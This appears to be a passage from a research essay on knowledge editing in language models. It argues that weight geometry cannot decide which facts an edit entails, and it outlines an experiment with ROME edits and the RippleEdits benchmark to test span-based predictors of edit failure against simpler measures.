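The spread of an edit can also depend on direction. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranged facts in hierarchies and found that edits at the top spread downwards more strongly than edits at the bottom spread upwards. The full gradient formula allows for this because the gain in *y*, as a share of the gain in *x*, is the cosine multiplied by the length of *g*(*y*) and divided by the length of *g*(*x*), so swapping the two facts can change the result. But these lengths depend on the weights that training produced, and the difference between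 the two directions need not match the logical relation between the facts.

No measure computed from the model's weights, the prompts and the request can show whether Mara's main language should change with her citizenship. That depends on her history, which the request leaves out. Those inputs are the same whichever history is true, so any measure computed from them is the same too.

Someone therefore has to supply the list of changes that an edit entails, as Cohen and colleagues did with their rules for RippleEdits. Geometry can then help determine whether a weight change can produce all the listed changes without altering other facts.

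### The missing experiment

A good test would begin with ROME edits to a single layer, where the theory makes its most definite predictions. RippleEdits suits the purpose because its rules already separate the facts that should change from those that should stay. The 839 requests about popular subjects that Huang and colleagues used would be a reasonable start. Before each edit, the experimenter would compute three numbers:

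1. The least disturbance that the edit must cause, with *C* built from the keys of the facts that should stay and from ordinary text.
2. The share of the edited fact's key that lies outside the span of the keys to preserve, with a cut-off fixed before anyone sees the results.
3. The smallest weight change that gives the edited fact and all the entailed facts their new values while the other facts keep theirs.

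The first two conditions should predict edit success and the scores for preservation and relation specificity. The third should predict logical generalization and the two compositionality scores, but only for methods that also write the entailed facts, as ChainEdit does. ROME writes only the requested fact, so the database theory adds nothing to gradients for predicting its entailed changes. The experimenter should score every request, because the usual practice of dropping failed edits would remove the cases that matter most for testing the theory.

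The new numbers also have to predict failed edits better than simpler measures such as GradSim, CLaRE, the largest single key overlap and fact popularity. RippleEdits already includes popularity data. Its popular subjects average 115 Wikidata facts and about 7,400 page views a day, compared with 13 facts and 68 views for its random subjects. Semantic distance is another measure to compare against, because Rinberg and colleagues describe side effects as the average change in a model's knowledge at each semantic distance from the target concept.

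Two more predictors are worth including where the data exist. *KnowledgeSmith* reports that facts at the bottom of a hierarchy are the easiest to edit reliably. With the editing method MEND and 1,000 training examples in biology, accuracy was 46.2% at the bottom and 38.9% at the top, but in physics it was slightly higher at the top. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion weights accepted a new fact in its prompt more readily if its answer had switched between right and wrong more often during training. It is unknown whether this also holds for weight edits.

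The new numbers should be judged by how much they improve predictions for new subjects when added to a model that already includes all the simpler predictors. A high correlation wouldn't be enough, since they will partly measure the same thing as CLaRE. A sharper test, based on the 100-key example, would compare requests whose keys have the same largest and average similarity to the protected facts' keys but differ in how much of each lies outside the span of those protected keys. The span condition gives a reason to expect different results for these matched requests, but pairwise similarity does not.

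The experimenter could also test causation by keeping the request fixed and protecting more keys. As the added keys shorten *k*⊥, the part of the edited key outside the span of the protected keys, the edit should fail more often or do more harm elsewhere. As a control, the experimenter would instead add the same number of keys at right angles to *k*⊥, which leaves its length unchanged. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with AlphaEdit's cut-off, edits failed more often on average under stronger protection, but the results did not show whether *k*⊥ predicts which requests fail.

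No result could refute the algebra. The uncertain part is the connection between a layer's outputs and the model's answers. Three results would count against the theory as a predictor of failed edits:

- The new numbers add nothing once CLaRE and popularity are in the model.
- Requests with a very short *k*⊥ succeed as often as the others, and their larger weight changes do no extra harm to the model's answers.
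- The least disturbance predicts how far the layer's outputs move but not which answers change, because later layers absorb the difference.

A geometric measure would challenge the claim that the list of entailed changes has to come from outside the model if it could separate the facts that should change from those that should stay, on relations that were not used to tune it. That result would mean the weights contain more of the logical relations between facts than GradSim and CLaRE have detected. The measure would still fail in cases like Mara's, but it might be right often enough to be useful.
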